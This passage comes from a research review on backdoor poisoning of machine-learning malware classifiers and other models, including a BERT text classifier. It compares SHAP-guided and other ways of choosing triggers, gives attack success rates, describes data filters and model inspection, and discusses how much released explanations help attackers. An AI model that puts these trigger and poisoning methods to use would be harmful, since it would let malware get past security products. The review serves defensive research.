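which is 14.1 when $p$ is 0.5%, 9.9 at 1% and 7.0 at 2%. Each extra poisoned file makes the trigger value less extreme, so the same learned weight moves the output less. EmberNN has batch normalisation between its layers, which rescales signals in much the same way.

This idea fits two other results. The combined strategy uses common values, which a few thousand more files hardly affect, and its results stayed about the same as poison was added. Extra poison generally strengthened the attack on LightGBM, whose decision trees depend only on the order of a feature's values, not on their scale.

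### Triggers that fit into working programs

So far the attacker has edited lists of numbers, but a real attacker has to edit programs that must still run afterwards. Severi and colleagues wrote a tool that modifies Windows files to carry a trigger, and found that they could use very few of EMBER's features for triggers.

They first discarded the hashed features, which are hard to control by editing a program, leaving 35. Some of these depend on each other. For example, adding a writable section to a file also raises its total number of sections. They then removed features that several others affect, leaving 17. These include the file's size, its timestamp, the version numbers in its header, and counts of URLs, file paths and certain kinds of section.

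One LightGBM trigger gave files a size of about 1.2 million bytes, 279 URLs, 41 writable sections and a timestamp from September 2011. It also set the major version of the required operating system to 38,078, which matches no version of Windows. Such a value can occur in real files and still look odd to anyone who examines it.

The restriction weakened the attack considerably. With 1% poisoning and the independent triggers that Severi and colleagues later used to test defences, LightGBM's accuracy on malware carrying the trigger was 55.8% with CountAbsSHAP values and 59.4% with MinPopulation values. With the combined trigger it was 83.2%, so about one malicious file in six evaded detection. EmberNN's accuracy was 41.0% with MinPopulation values and 84.6% with the combined trigger. The combined strategy probably weakened so much against EmberNN because most of the features that make malware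 look harmless were no longer available. Doubling the poison to 2% restored the LightGBM attack to roughly the strength it had at 1% without the restriction.

To check that edited programs still worked, Severi and colleagues randomly chose 100 harmless and 100 malicious files, tried to add a trigger for each model, and ran the edited files for up to two minutes in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. The editing tool failed on about a quarter to a third of the files, nearly always because the file was already larger than the trigger's target size. The sandbox and two commercial antivirus engines still classified all the harmless files that received the trigger as benign, so the labels in a poisoned training set would remain correct.

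Malicious files were less likely than harmless ones to keep working with the trigger added. Of the malicious files that could take the trigger, 61–66% still behaved maliciously. Editing did not cause every loss, because the sandbox had detected malicious behaviour in only 93 of the 100 originals. Severi and colleagues estimate that an attacker could use up to 75% of the harmless files and 47% of the malware, counting files that could not take the trigger as unusable. An attacker who writes new malware can design it to fit the trigger from the start.

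Padding programs to set the file-size feature seems to cause much of the damage to their behaviour. Tian and colleagues edited 200 programs without this padding, and more than 84% kept their behaviour. Most of the failures came from programs that check their own integrity or from a damaged table of imported functions.

### PDF files and Android apps

Severi and colleagues also tried the combined strategy on two other kinds of malware, using classifiers from earlier research. Both attacks made only changes that should preserve a file's behaviour.

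The PDF experiment used Contagio, a collection of 10,000 documents, half of them malicious, with 135 features each. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Bugs in the editing software limited the trigger to 30 features and the poison to files that the software had edited correctly. At 1.5% poisoning, the classifier's accuracy on trigger-carrying malware averaged 21.09%. Results varied widely between the 50 runs at lower poisoning rates, probably because the dataset is so small that 1.5% of it is at most 150 files.

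The Drebin dataset contains 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless Android apps, with over 545,000 features recorded as present or absent for each. Severi and colleagues cut the features to 991 and used a surrogate LightGBM model to compute SHAP values. The trigger could only add features that an app declares in its manifest, namely the permissions and hardware it requests. With 2% of the training data poisoned, a trigger of 30 features reduced the accuracy of the target, a linear support vector machine, to 42.9% on malware carrying the trigger. Its accuracy on apps without the trigger fell by at most 0.03%.

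Evasion may also explain part of the Android results. Tian and colleagues' combined trigger, with 16 features and no poisoning, cut accuracy on malware to 8.6% for a neural network trained on newer apps. That trigger could use any feature in their reduced set. When they allowed only features that are easy to add safely, and built the trigger from a different set of apps, the explanation-guided triggers lost this advantage. Severi and colleagues' Android trigger was similarly restricted, so poisoning may account for more of its success.

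### Filtering the poisoned data

A company could try to remove the poisoned files before training. Severi and colleagues tested three filters on triggers built from the 17 editable features, with 6,000 poisoned files among 300,000 harmless ones. They assumed the defender knows the attacker will target important features, and ran the filters on only the 32 most important ones.

- Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the files labelled benign vary most, scores each file by its position along that direction and removes the 15% with the highest scores.
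- HDBSCAN groups files into dense clusters. The defender then removes files with a probability based on how tightly their cluster holds together, on the theory that poisoned files form an unusually tight one.
- Isolation Forest splits the data again and again at random values of random features. A file that ends up on its own after few splits is unusual, and the filter removes it.

The table gives the number of poisoned files that each filter removed.

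| Model | Trigger | Spectral signatures | HDBSCAN | Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Independent, MinPopulation | 962 | 3,825 | 6,000 |
| LightGBM | Independent, CountAbsSHAP | 961 | 3,372 | 6,000 |
| LightGBM | Combined | 328 | 1,607 | 204 |
| EmberNN | Independent, MinPopulation | 906 | 3,075 | 6,000 |
| EmberNN | Independent, CountAbsSHAP | 906 | 2,499 | 6,000 |
| EmberNN | Combined | 904 | 1,610 | 175 |

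Spectral signatures did about as well as removing 15% of the files at random, which would have caught around 900 poisoned ones. HDBSCAN caught more of the independent triggers, but it removed 31% to 46% of the harmless files.

Isolation Forest removed every file poisoned with an independent trigger, along with 4–5% of the harmless files. After retraining on the remaining files, both models caught more than 99% of the malware carrying the trigger. With the combined trigger, the filter could barely distinguish poisoned files from harmless ones, removing about 3% of the poisoned files and 3–4% of the harmless ones.

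Even against independent triggers, Isolation Forest worked only when the data was narrowed to 32 features. When it ran on all 2,351, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files, because fewer than 1% of random splits fall on one of the trigger's 17 features and the other splits separate files for unrelated reasons. Tian and colleagues also tested the filter, with its default settings, against their own attack on EMBER. It removed 6,839 harmless files and none of the 30 poisoned ones.

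In 2021, an attacker limited to 17 features had to choose between a trigger that worked better against an unprotected LightGBM model and one that still worked after filtering with Isolation Forest. The independent trigger got 41–44% of malware past the unprotected model, but less than 1% after filtering. The combined trigger got about 17% past the unprotected model and 16% after filtering.

### Defences that look at the model's errors

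A later defence can catch the combined trigger as well. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, use the model's errors to decide which files to trust:

1. Use a decision tree to find the 16 most important features, and cluster the files labelled benign on those features alone.
2. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with all the malware.
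3. Measure the model's loss (its error) on each remaining cluster, and add the clusters with the lowest loss to the training set.
4. Retrain and repeat until the training set includes 80% of the clusters.
5. Discard the clusters left over, or use the changes in loss seen along the way to pick out the suspicious ones.

The defence relies on the fact that a model trained on clean data tends to make large errors on files with the trigger, and that these errors shrink only when the model trains on files that share the trigger. The table gives attack success rates against LightGBM on a tenth of the EMBER data when the defender used changes in loss to choose which clusters to discard.

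| Poisoning rate | Independent, no defence | Independent, with defence | Combined, no defence | Combined, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 34.3% | 6.5% | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 59.4% | 6.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 98.7% | 7.0% | 49.0% | 1.5% |

The defended models flagged 2.0–2.4% of harmless files, a high rate for a security product, partly because the defence discarded some clean clusters. When the defender kept suspicious files and replaced the values of their most important features, the rate fell to about 1.7%, but the attack often still worked. An attacker who knows about the defence could mix unimportant features into the trigger so that the poisoned files no longer cluster on the important ones. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues expect this to make the backdoor harder to find but weaker.

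Another option is to inspect the finished model. A detector called MNTD trains many small-scale clean and backdoored models, then learns to tell them apart by their outputs. *Jigsaw Puzzle* reports that MNTD separated clean models from those with a backdoor designed to protect all malware with an AUC of 0.960, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It needed 4,608 models for training and missed backdoors designed to protect a single malware family.

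### Effectiveness and detectability in 2026

The 2021 trade-off looks less favourable to defenders when the attacker also chooses which harmless files to poison. Utomo and colleagues compared value selectors on a fifth of the labelled training data from EMBER's 2018 edition and a fifth of the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024. They restricted triggers to 17 features on the older data and 19 on the newer. The table gives attack success rates at 1% poisoning, averaged over three runs, when the attacker poisoned harmless files picked at random and when the attacker poisoned ones that resembled malware. Quantile95 is a simple selector that takes a value near the top of each feature's usual range.

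| Value selector | 2018, random files | 2018, malware-like files | 2024, random files | 2024, malware-like files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinPopulation | 77.7% | 97.9% | 15.7% | 99.1% |
| CountAbsSHAP | 69.7% | 98.9% | 15.4% | 99.0% |
| Combined | 46.9% | 86.9% | 7.2% | 72.3% |
| CorrCountAbsSHAP | 28.8% | 79.3% | 11.4% | 98.9% |
| Quantile95 | 45.6% | 93.7% | 9.7% | 92.7% |

With randomly chosen files, the attack was weak on the newer data whatever values it used. With malware-like files, every selector in the table succeeded more than 70% of the time, including the combined strategy and CorrCountAbsSHAP, the two whose poisoned files Isolation Forest mostly missed. On the 2024 data, CorrCountAbsSHAP nearly matched the strongest selectors. Quantile95 chooses its values without attributions, yet its success rate stayed above 90% on both datasets. Isolation Forest found only 6.3% of Quantile95's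 poisoned files on the older data and 29.1% on the newer.

The other 2021 filters showed a similar pattern. With malware-like files, HDBSCAN found 64–77% of the files poisoned with MinPopulation or CountAbsSHAP values, but 27–44% of those poisoned with CorrCountAbsSHAP or Quantile95 values. Spectral signatures found 59–98% of the first group and 1–10% of the second.

Some of the averages come from runs whose results varied widely. The standard deviation was about 19 percentage points for CorrCountAbsSHAP on the 2018 data and 18 for the combined selector on the 2024 data, both with malware-like files. Utomo and colleagues also did not test the 2024 defence based on the model's errors. It might do better than the older filters here, because a clean model is more likely to make large errors on harmless files that resemble malware.

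## Whether attributions choose better triggers than other methods

The 2021 experiments by Severi, Meyer and colleagues show that triggers chosen with SHAP values can work. But all three of their strategies used SHAP values to rank features, so the results do not show how much worse an attacker would do with a different ranking or none.

*Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* (Xu, Abad and Picek, 2023) states that SHAP made the 2021 attack up to three times as successful as a greedy algorithm that used no explanations. This appears to be a mistake, because the greedy algorithm in the 2021 work is the combined strategy, which uses SHAP values to pick both features and values. Tian and colleagues describe it the same way. Some gaps in the 2021 results are about that large, such as the one between the independent and combined triggers built from editable features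 and used against EmberNN, but both of those triggers relied on SHAP.

A fair test would change only the method for choosing the trigger and keep the model, the poisoned files and the trigger size the same. Few studies do this, and those that come closest suggest a smaller benefit from SHAP than comparisons between whole attacks do.

### Network traffic

Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, attacked models that look for malicious traffic in summaries of network connections, such as the number of packets sent in 30 seconds. Their attacker can add connections but cannot remove any or change labels. They compared four ways of choosing the eight features on which to base a trigger:

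- SHAP sums attributions over many inputs, as in the malware attack, and requires queries to the target model.
- Entropy trains a decision tree on the attacker's own data and ranks features by how much information they give the tree about the class.
- Gini does the same with another standard measure of how well a feature separates the classes.
- Random picks eight features by chance.

The attacker then used the same procedure to turn the chosen features into connections. On recordings of a botnet called Neris, Entropy was the most successful method on average, against both gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. It reached a 95% success rate at 1% poisoning. Random selection sometimes picked useful features but did worse overall. SHAP did no better on average than the two rankings from decision trees. On a second botnet dataset and two application-recognition tasks, SHAP and Entropy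 performed about equally well.

So knowing which features were important helped, but the attacker could learn this without any explanation of the target model. However, the attacker's data closely resembled the company's, since it came from the same recording as the test data. Results also varied a lot between runs, partly because some triggers needed more connections than others, and larger triggers tended to work better.

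The choice of ranking made little difference to detection either. Isolation Forest, trained on clean data, had an F1 score below 0.02 on the poisoned data whether the attacker used SHAP or Entropy. The model's input features mattered far more. When the neural network used features that another network had learned from blocks of 100 connections, Entropy's success rate was only 6.6% at 1% poisoning, rising to 63.4% at 10%.

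### Reinforcement learning, text and radio signals

The clearest evidence that SHAP values predict where a trigger will work comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) backdoored agents that control simulated machines, such as a one-legged hopping robot. Their trigger sets one of the agent's readings, such as a joint angle, to a fixed value. The attacker can change the agent's observations, actions and rewards during training, and so is much more powerful than one who submits files to an anti-malware company.

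In four tasks, Li and colleagues tried the trigger on each reading in turn. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 using the harmonic mean of the attack's success rate and the agent's performance on its normal task. Readings with larger average absolute SHAP values generally gave higher scores, and a badly chosen reading could score below 0.2.

However, an attacker who changed every reading at once, which requires no ranking, scored between 0.96 and 0.996, compared with 0.97 to 0.999 for changing only the reading with the largest SHAP value. SHAP therefore mattered mainly to an attacker who wanted to change as few readings as possible. The trigger's value was also critical, as a random value scored between 0.16 and 0.29 even when the attacker had chosen the best reading.

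Li and colleagues also compared their complete attack with five earlier ones. It had the best average score on each of the nine tasks, but its lead over the runner-up ranged from 0.002 to 0.21. The complete attack also optimises the trigger's value and the time at which poisoning begins, so the lead cannot be credited to SHAP alone.

In *Trigger Where It Hurts*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2025) use attributions to decide where to put the trigger in a text. Their system, Sensitron, predicts which words are most sensitive and refines the prediction with approximate SHAP values. In one experiment, they took two existing attacks on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They kept the original triggers but moved them to the positions Sensitron chose. One attack's success rate rose from 91.2% to 96.5%, and the other's from 94.5% to 97.8%.

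Those gains are small because the original attacks already worked well. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training examples and changed their labels, which makes a backdoor much easier to plant. In a separate comparison of complete trigger generators, Sensitron succeeded 97.8% of the time, against 88.7% for inserting random words and 96.2% for phrases written by a large language model. Its advantage was greater when fewer examples were poisoned. Zhao and colleagues report that it succeeded 85.4% of the time with 0.1% of the examples poisoned, while the other methods needed at least 1% to do about as well. But Sensitron also generates its own trigger phrases, so choosing better positions may explain only part of that advantage.

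Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, attacked neural networks that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. They used SHAP to choose which part of the signal to alter. The table gives success rates for their attack and two earlier ones at about 4% poisoning. A higher signal-to-noise ratio means a clearer signal.

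| Signal-to-noise ratio | SHAP-guided | Random-location attack | Input-agnostic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 68.7% | 22.7% | 41.4% |
| −4 dB | 70.6% | 39.3% | 46.9% |
| 8 dB | 79.4% | 65.1% | 78.2% |
| 16 dB | 80.3% | 73.6% | 80.5% |

The SHAP-guided attack did far better on noisy signals but only matched the input-agnostic attack on the clearest ones. Salmi and Bogucka suggest that it does better under noise because it targets the part of the signal the model is most sensitive to, so noise is less likely to mask the trigger. But the attacks also use different trigger values, and the earlier ones alter the signal after reception instead of before transmission, so the experiment cannot separate these effects from the choice of position.

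### When the least important features work better

All of these attacks are based on the assumption that a trigger should go where the model is most sensitive. Xu and colleagues instead tested triggers placed where the model is least sensitive. They used graph neural networks, which classify each item using its own features and its links to other items. The items were scientific papers linked by citations, and the features recorded which words each paper contained.

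Xu and colleagues used GNNExplainer, an explanation tool, to rank each paper's features by importance. They put the trigger in either the top 5% or the bottom 5%. In both cases they poisoned 10% of the training papers and changed their labels. The table gives success rates for two types of network and two datasets.

| Network and dataset | Most important features | Least important features |
|---|---|---|
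| GCN, Cora | 90.1% | 98.7% |
| GCN, CiteSeer | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| GAT, Cora | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| GAT, CiteSeer | 98.5% | 99.9% |

Triggers placed in the least important features worked better in all four cases, though by only one or two percentage points in three of them. In the fourth, Xu and colleagues found that when the attack failed, the network had usually recognised the paper's original features and assigned its original class. They think a trigger placed among the important features has to compete with patterns the network already uses.

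This result is weak evidence about malware. The attacker changed labels, which forces the network to rely on the trigger because the paper's other features point to a different class. Clean-label poisoning creates much less pressure to rely on the trigger. The trigger's position also varied from paper to paper, whereas a malware trigger uses the same features in every file. Xu and colleagues also did not test random positions. About 95% of randomly chosen features would fall outside the most important 5%, so an attacker with no explanations might have done nearly as well.

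### Triggers in sparse regions

Tian and colleagues argue instead that a good malware trigger depends more on lying where there is little data than on having features that point towards goodware. Few ordinary files then counteract the poisoned ones, which is also the reasoning behind MinPopulation.

Their method looks for features on which most files have similar values, then picks values for those features that hardly any file has. This requires only counts from a dataset. They compared it with the three SHAP strategies from 2021 on a neural network trained on EMBER, giving every strategy the same number of poisoned files and trigger features.

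They also tested two ways of choosing which harmless files to poison. One, from earlier research, chose the files closest to the malware the attacker wanted to hide. The other chose files that were untypical of goodware, according to a classifier. The table gives success rates with 8 trigger features.

| Trigger | 30 files, closest to malware | 300 files, closest to malware | 30 files, untypical | 300 files, untypical |
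|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse regions | 99.96% | 98.7% | 99.98% | 99.97% |
| Independent, CountAbsSHAP values | 45.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 98.5% |
| Independent, MinPopulation values | 50.7% | 85.3% | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Combined | 49.0% | 52.9% | 66.1% | 85.9% |

With 30 poisoned files chosen for their closeness to malware (0.01% of the harmless training files), the sparse-region trigger succeeded about twice as often as any SHAP trigger. But with 300 atypical files, the success rates of the independent SHAP triggers came within 1.5 percentage points of the sparse-region trigger's.

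The choice of files could matter as much as the choice of trigger. Switching to atypical files roughly doubled the success of the independent SHAP triggers when the attacker had 30 files. In Utomo and colleagues' results on the 2024 data, poisoning malware-like files raised success rates far more than any change of value selector did. In both studies, the attacker can select the files using a model's predictions, without attributions.

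Tian and colleagues then limited the attacker to 16 features that are easy to edit in a working program. Even when the strategies used the same features and differed only in their values, the sparse-region trigger did better against the neural network, so its advantage did not depend on finding better features. An attacker who can put every editable feature into the trigger does not need to rank them.

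The sparse-region trigger had no such advantage against LightGBM, or against a random forest that classified PDF files. Tian and colleagues attribute this to decision trees' if-then rules. Feature scaling, which affects neural networks but not trees, may also contribute.

The results for Android apps were mixed too. With 16 trigger features and 100 poisoned apps chosen for their closeness to malware, the combined SHAP trigger succeeded 87.4% of the time and the sparse-region trigger 73.9%. With untypical apps, the sparse-region trigger did better, succeeding 98.3% of the time compared with 92.4% for the SHAP trigger. The SHAP trigger started with an advantage because it worked as an evasion attack even without poisoning. Android features are also only present or absent, so they offer fewer rare values to exploit.

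### Triggers learned for one malware family

*Jigsaw Puzzle* learns the trigger directly instead of ranking features. Its algorithm alternates between adjusting a trigger and training a local backdoored model, to find a trigger that gets one chosen family of malware past the classifier while leaving other malware detectable. The idea is that malware authors have little reason to protect programs other than their own.

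The experiments used about 150,000 Android apps, including 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families. With 0.1% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded on 74% to 98% of the target family's apps across ten families. The trigger also got between 9% and 66% of other malware past the classifier, so it was not always as selective as intended.

*Jigsaw Puzzle* also reran the 2021 attack on the same data, using the original code and the combined strategy. The table compares the two attacks when restricted to features that can be added to real apps.

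| Attack | Malware protected | Poisoning rate | Trigger features | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-guided | All | 0.1% | 30 | 33.7% |
| SHAP-guided | All | 4% | 30 | 52.7% |
| SHAP-guided | All | 4% | 80 | 89.1% |
| Jigsaw Puzzle | Mobisec family | 0.1% | 31 | 92.5% |
| Jigsaw Puzzle | Leadbolt family | 0.1% | 6 | 79.1% |
| Jigsaw Puzzle | Tencentprotect family | 0.1% | 53 | 92.0% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the learned triggers succeeded more than twice as often as the SHAP-guided trigger, but the two attacks had different tasks. The SHAP-guided trigger has to work on all malware, while each learned trigger has to work on one family whose members resemble each other. The learned triggers could also draw on 2,171 features, because the attacker took pieces of code from harmless apps, while the SHAP-guided attack could choose from 309 permissions and hardware requests. Either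 difference could explain much of the gap.

The learned triggers were also harder to detect. MNTD, the detector that inspects finished models, separated models with the SHAP-guided backdoor from clean ones with an AUC of 0.862. For the three selective backdoors, its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.53, barely better than chance.

The same paper has more direct evidence on the value of SHAP. To check that MNTD worked on malware classifiers, the researchers built an ordinary backdoor from the 10 to 20 features that most strongly indicated a harmless app in a linear support vector machine. It succeeded 99.98% of the time. The trigger could use any of 10,000 features, and 10 to 20 strong signs of harmlessness might have fooled even a clean model. Still, an attacker with that much freedom evidently does not need SHAP values to find features that make malware look harmless.

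### What hiding attributions would prevent

Hiding attributions would probably do little to stop an attacker who has data similar to the company's. Such an attacker can rank features with a decision tree or a linear model, or look for rare values in the data. The attacker may also be able to compute SHAP values without the service's explanations.

Hiding attributions would be more effective against an attacker who can query the model but has little labelled data. Random choices did worse than informed ones for both network traffic and reinforcement learning, so that attacker would do somewhat worse if forced to guess. Hiding attributions might also hinder the combined strategy and its inconspicuous triggers, though an attacker can choose fairly inconspicuous values without attributions by using Utomo and colleagues' Quantile95 selector.

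None of these studies compares SHAP with random selection on a single malware classifier where the attacker can edit many features, while keeping the trigger's values and the poisoned files fixed. SHAP could help more in that setting than it did for network traffic, where eight features were enough.

A defence that changes the training data can work against attackers whether or not they use attributions. Tian and colleagues removed the sparse regions by cutting off extreme values and merging rarely used ranges until each held at least 8% of the files. Small numbers of poisoned files then no longer created a working backdoor in the EMBER network, even when the attacker knew about the defence and could edit any feature. When the attacker poisoned more than 15% of the training set, the network still caught about 30% of the malware carrying the trigger. The defence also raised false alarms from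 0.48% to 0.74% of harmless files. On Android apps, where the defence could only drop rare features, it made the classifier modestly more robust.

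## How much the explanation service adds to what an attacker can already learn

An attacker who uses a service's explanations might have done just as well without them. To find out what releasing explanations costs in security, one has to compare the same attacker with and without them. Oksuz and colleagues call the difference marginal leakage:

$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}}=M(A\mid o,e,K,Q)-M(A\mid o,K,Q).$$

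$M$ is the score of an attack $A$, such as its success rate, $o$ is the model's prediction and $e$ is the explanation. The attacker's other knowledge $K$ and query budget $Q$ are the same in both terms. If an attacker with explanations gets 80% of malware past a classifier, and 75% without them, the marginal leakage is 5 percentage points.

Studies rarely isolate how much the explanations add, because a new attack usually changes several things at once. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that use explanations to copy a model, to learn whether a record was in its training data, or to reconstruct private inputs. One group ran the same model-copying attack with and without explanations. The explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points on a harder set of colour photographs. Another group removed the explanations from its attack on training-data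 privacy and still beat older attacks by a wide margin, so much of the improvement came from something other than the explanations. The review does not cover backdoor attacks, but the same subtraction works for them with the attack success rate as $M$.

### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways in which an attacker can get hold of an explanation:

- Target-released: the service returns an explanation for the attacker's own query.
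- Attacker-derived: the attacker works out an explanation from the service's predictions, or from a surrogate model.
- Secondary disclosure: the attacker gets an explanation that the service made for somebody else, through sharing, a leak or theft.
- Privileged access: the attacker uses information normally available only to people who train or debug the model.
- Released global artifact: the owner publishes an explanation of the whole model, such as a simplified copy of it.

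Any of these could help someone build a backdoor. For instance, a published chart of the model's most important features would give the attacker a ranking without any queries. But Nguyen and colleagues consider only explanations that the target releases, and XRand randomises only those.

The owner of a service can withhold, limit or randomise the explanations it releases, but this does not affect an attacker who computes explanations independently. The main ways to do this are to run KernelSHAP on the service's prediction scores, which takes many queries, or to train a surrogate model on similar data and explain its predictions, which may take none. The surrogate's explanations are useful only if both models rely on much the same features. Released explanations have a similar weakness once the owner retrains the model, because they describe the earlier version.

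### The 2021 attackers who received no explanations

Severi and colleagues tested several attackers who had to derive their own explanations. The table shows LightGBM's accuracy on malware carrying the trigger after 1% of its training data was poisoned. The last column is for an attacker who could compute SHAP values directly on the target model and its training data.

| Source of the SHAP values | Trigger | Accuracy | Accuracy with direct access |
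|---|---|---|---|
| EmberNN surrogate | Combined, any 16 features | about 17.7% | 0.8%, with only 0.25% poisoning |
| LightGBM surrogate trained on 20% of the data | Independent, any 16 features | within about 4 points of direct access | – |
| KernelSHAP queries to the target | Independent, 17 editable features | 44.6% | 55.8% |
| EmberNN surrogate trained on 20% of the data | Combined, 17 editable features | about 89.2% | 83.2% |

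The first attacker had the training data but not the model, and used a neural network, EmberNN, to choose a trigger for LightGBM, a set of decision trees. Accuracy fell by about 82.3 points even though the two kinds of model work very differently. Triggers chosen with LightGBM also worked against EmberNN. The second attacker used the same kind of model as the company but had only 120,000 of the company's 600,000 labelled files, and did almost as well as an attacker with all of them.

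Severi and colleagues also limited surrogate attackers to the 17 features that their tool could edit in working programs. Accuracy on trigger-carrying malware averaged 54.53% for LightGBM and 56.76% for EmberNN. The LightGBM figure is about the same as the best result with direct access, 55.8%. For EmberNN, direct access with MinPopulation values had lowered accuracy to 41.0%, so the attack was less effective with a surrogate.

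The KernelSHAP result is harder to interpret. Severi and colleagues describe an attacker using KernelSHAP as slightly weaker than one with a model-specific explainer. In their tests of defences, however, the KernelSHAP trigger left accuracy lower, at 44.62% compared with 55.8% for the direct-access trigger. Better explanations should not make an attack worse, so the gap probably reflects variation between runs or differences in set-up. Other gaps of about ten points in these experiments may be just as uninformative.

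None of these attackers received explanations from a service. Direct access gives an attacker exact SHAP values for the whole training set, which is more than a service would return for files the attacker submits. The gap between direct access and derived explanations is therefore a rough upper limit on what a service could add to the same attack. By this measure, a service could add at most around 17 points for the attacker with the wrong kind of model, 4 for the attacker with a fifth of the data, and 6 for the attacker with both handicaps and only the editable features.

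These upper limits apply to well-informed attackers. All of them knew which features the classifier used, and even the least informed had 120,000 of the company's own training files. Nobody has yet published the matched test needed to measure marginal leakage. Severi and colleagues did not test an attacker who had only the explanations returned for their own files, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test a surrogate attacker against XRand.

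### An attack without any attributions

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested an attacker who had less data and no attributions of any kind. The attacker saw 10% of the training files in Bodmas, a collection of Windows programs, and trained a surrogate neural network on them. The attacker then used the network's gradients to find a single change to the 17 editable features that made malware look harmless, and used this change as the backdoor trigger.

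The target in the results below is a neural network. Yang and colleagues scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and limited the size of the change.

| Limit on the change | Malware missed without poisoning | Malware missed with 1,000 poisoned files |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 100% |

The attack succeeded without explanations, but most of its success came from ordinary evasion, which doesn't require a backdoor. Even with the smallest change, poisoning added only about 8 points.

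Poisoning contributed more on Android apps. When the attacker added up to 50 features, the target missed 72.1% of malware without poisoning and 87.8% with 4,000 poisoned apps. The attacker had identified useful features by running logistic regression on its own 10% of the data. Yang and colleagues changed only lists of features. They also attacked only neural networks, so their results are weak evidence about decision trees.

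### What a released explanation saves the attacker

Released explanations are worth most to an attacker who has little data or can send few queries.

An attacker needs far fewer queries if the service returns SHAP values. In the earlier example, the attacker needed explanations for about 800 files to tell two similar features apart, and such a service supplies these in about 800 requests. An attacker who instead runs KernelSHAP has to estimate 2,351 attributions per file, of which 2,350 are independent because their total is fixed. Unless the attacker assumes that most attributions are zero, the regression needs at least 2,350 model evaluations per file, or about 1.9 million for 800 files. Estimates from so few evaluations would still be noisy.

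An attacker interested only in the 17 editable features needs far fewer evaluations, at least 16 per file, or 12,800 in all. That may be why the query-only attack was feasible in 2021, although Severi and colleagues warn that it took a lot of computation.

Oksuz and colleagues point out that one request for an explanation may make the service evaluate its model many times, so a "query" can mean very different amounts of work. They recommend reporting both the number of requests and the number of model evaluations. If the budget counts only requests, marginal leakage could be large at 1,000 requests and close to zero at several million.

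Research on copying models also shows that explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, a copy of a digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels. In another, copying a photograph classifier to the same accuracy took 2.5 million queries with gradients and 20 million without. These services returned gradients for images, not SHAP values for software, and the reduction tended to be smaller for more complex models. Still, an attacker who cannot train a surrogate on existing data could use such queries to build one.

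Explanations also add more to what an attacker can learn when a service otherwise returns only labels. If a classifier is 99% sure that a file is malware, removing any one feature will probably leave the label unchanged, so an attacker who tests features one at a time learns almost nothing. A SHAP explanation shows how far each feature moved the score. For malware, however, an attacker can instead train a surrogate model on public files that antivirus engines have already labelled. Attackers would have fewer alternatives in fields where both the data and the labels are private.

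Released explanations may also tell the attacker which features the model uses. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work by Suciu and colleagues showing that such knowledge is important for both evasion and poisoning. If an explanation names the features, those names might help an outsider more than the attributions themselves. The 2021 experiments cannot show how much, because every attacker in them already knew the features.

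### Which deployments are exposed

The attack that Nguyen and colleagues describe works only if the same company returns attributions to people it has no reason to trust, uses features those people can identify and edit, and trains on data they can supply.

Anti-malware companies that use public feeds meet the last condition. They may partly meet the second, because many features are obvious from the structure of executable files, although a vendor's exact list may be secret. The first condition is the most doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues point to general explanation tools from Microsoft and IBM, but do not name a malware service that returns SHAP values to anyone who submits a file. The public platforms described earlier return antivirus engines' verdicts. A security product that explained its alerts to customers would come closer to meeting the condition, since an attacker could become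 a customer.

Conditions may differ in other industries. For example, a lender might explain its refusals using details that applicants entered themselves, but train its model on loans it has made. To poison that data, an attacker would have to take out many loans and repay them.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 271 people working with AI in industry, suggests that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. The survey found that companies generally let outsiders query a model and see its outputs, or give them no access at all. Studies of backdoors tended to assume that attackers could alter more training data than companies allow, and studies of model copying assumed unrealistically many queries. Even so, some respondents' systems met the basic conditions for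 each of the six types of attack in the survey, including backdoors.

These findings affect the value of explanations in opposite ways. A tight query limit makes a released explanation more valuable, because it makes KernelSHAP impractical. But if outsiders cannot add training data, they cannot plant this kind of backdoor, whatever explanations they receive. Grosse and colleagues also found that industrial datasets often have fewer features than research datasets, which would make explanations easier to derive.

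### How exposed the public feeds are

There is better evidence that attackers can get misleading files into public malware feeds. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) hid small files that antivirus engines recognise as malicious, one of them only 22 bytes long, inside harmless Android apps. This changed neither the apps' behaviour nor the features that three well-known malware classifiers would extract from them.

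Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 of the altered apps to VirusTotal. All 160 were flagged as malicious, by an average of 13 of 62 engines. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without adding anything, and no engine flagged any of them.

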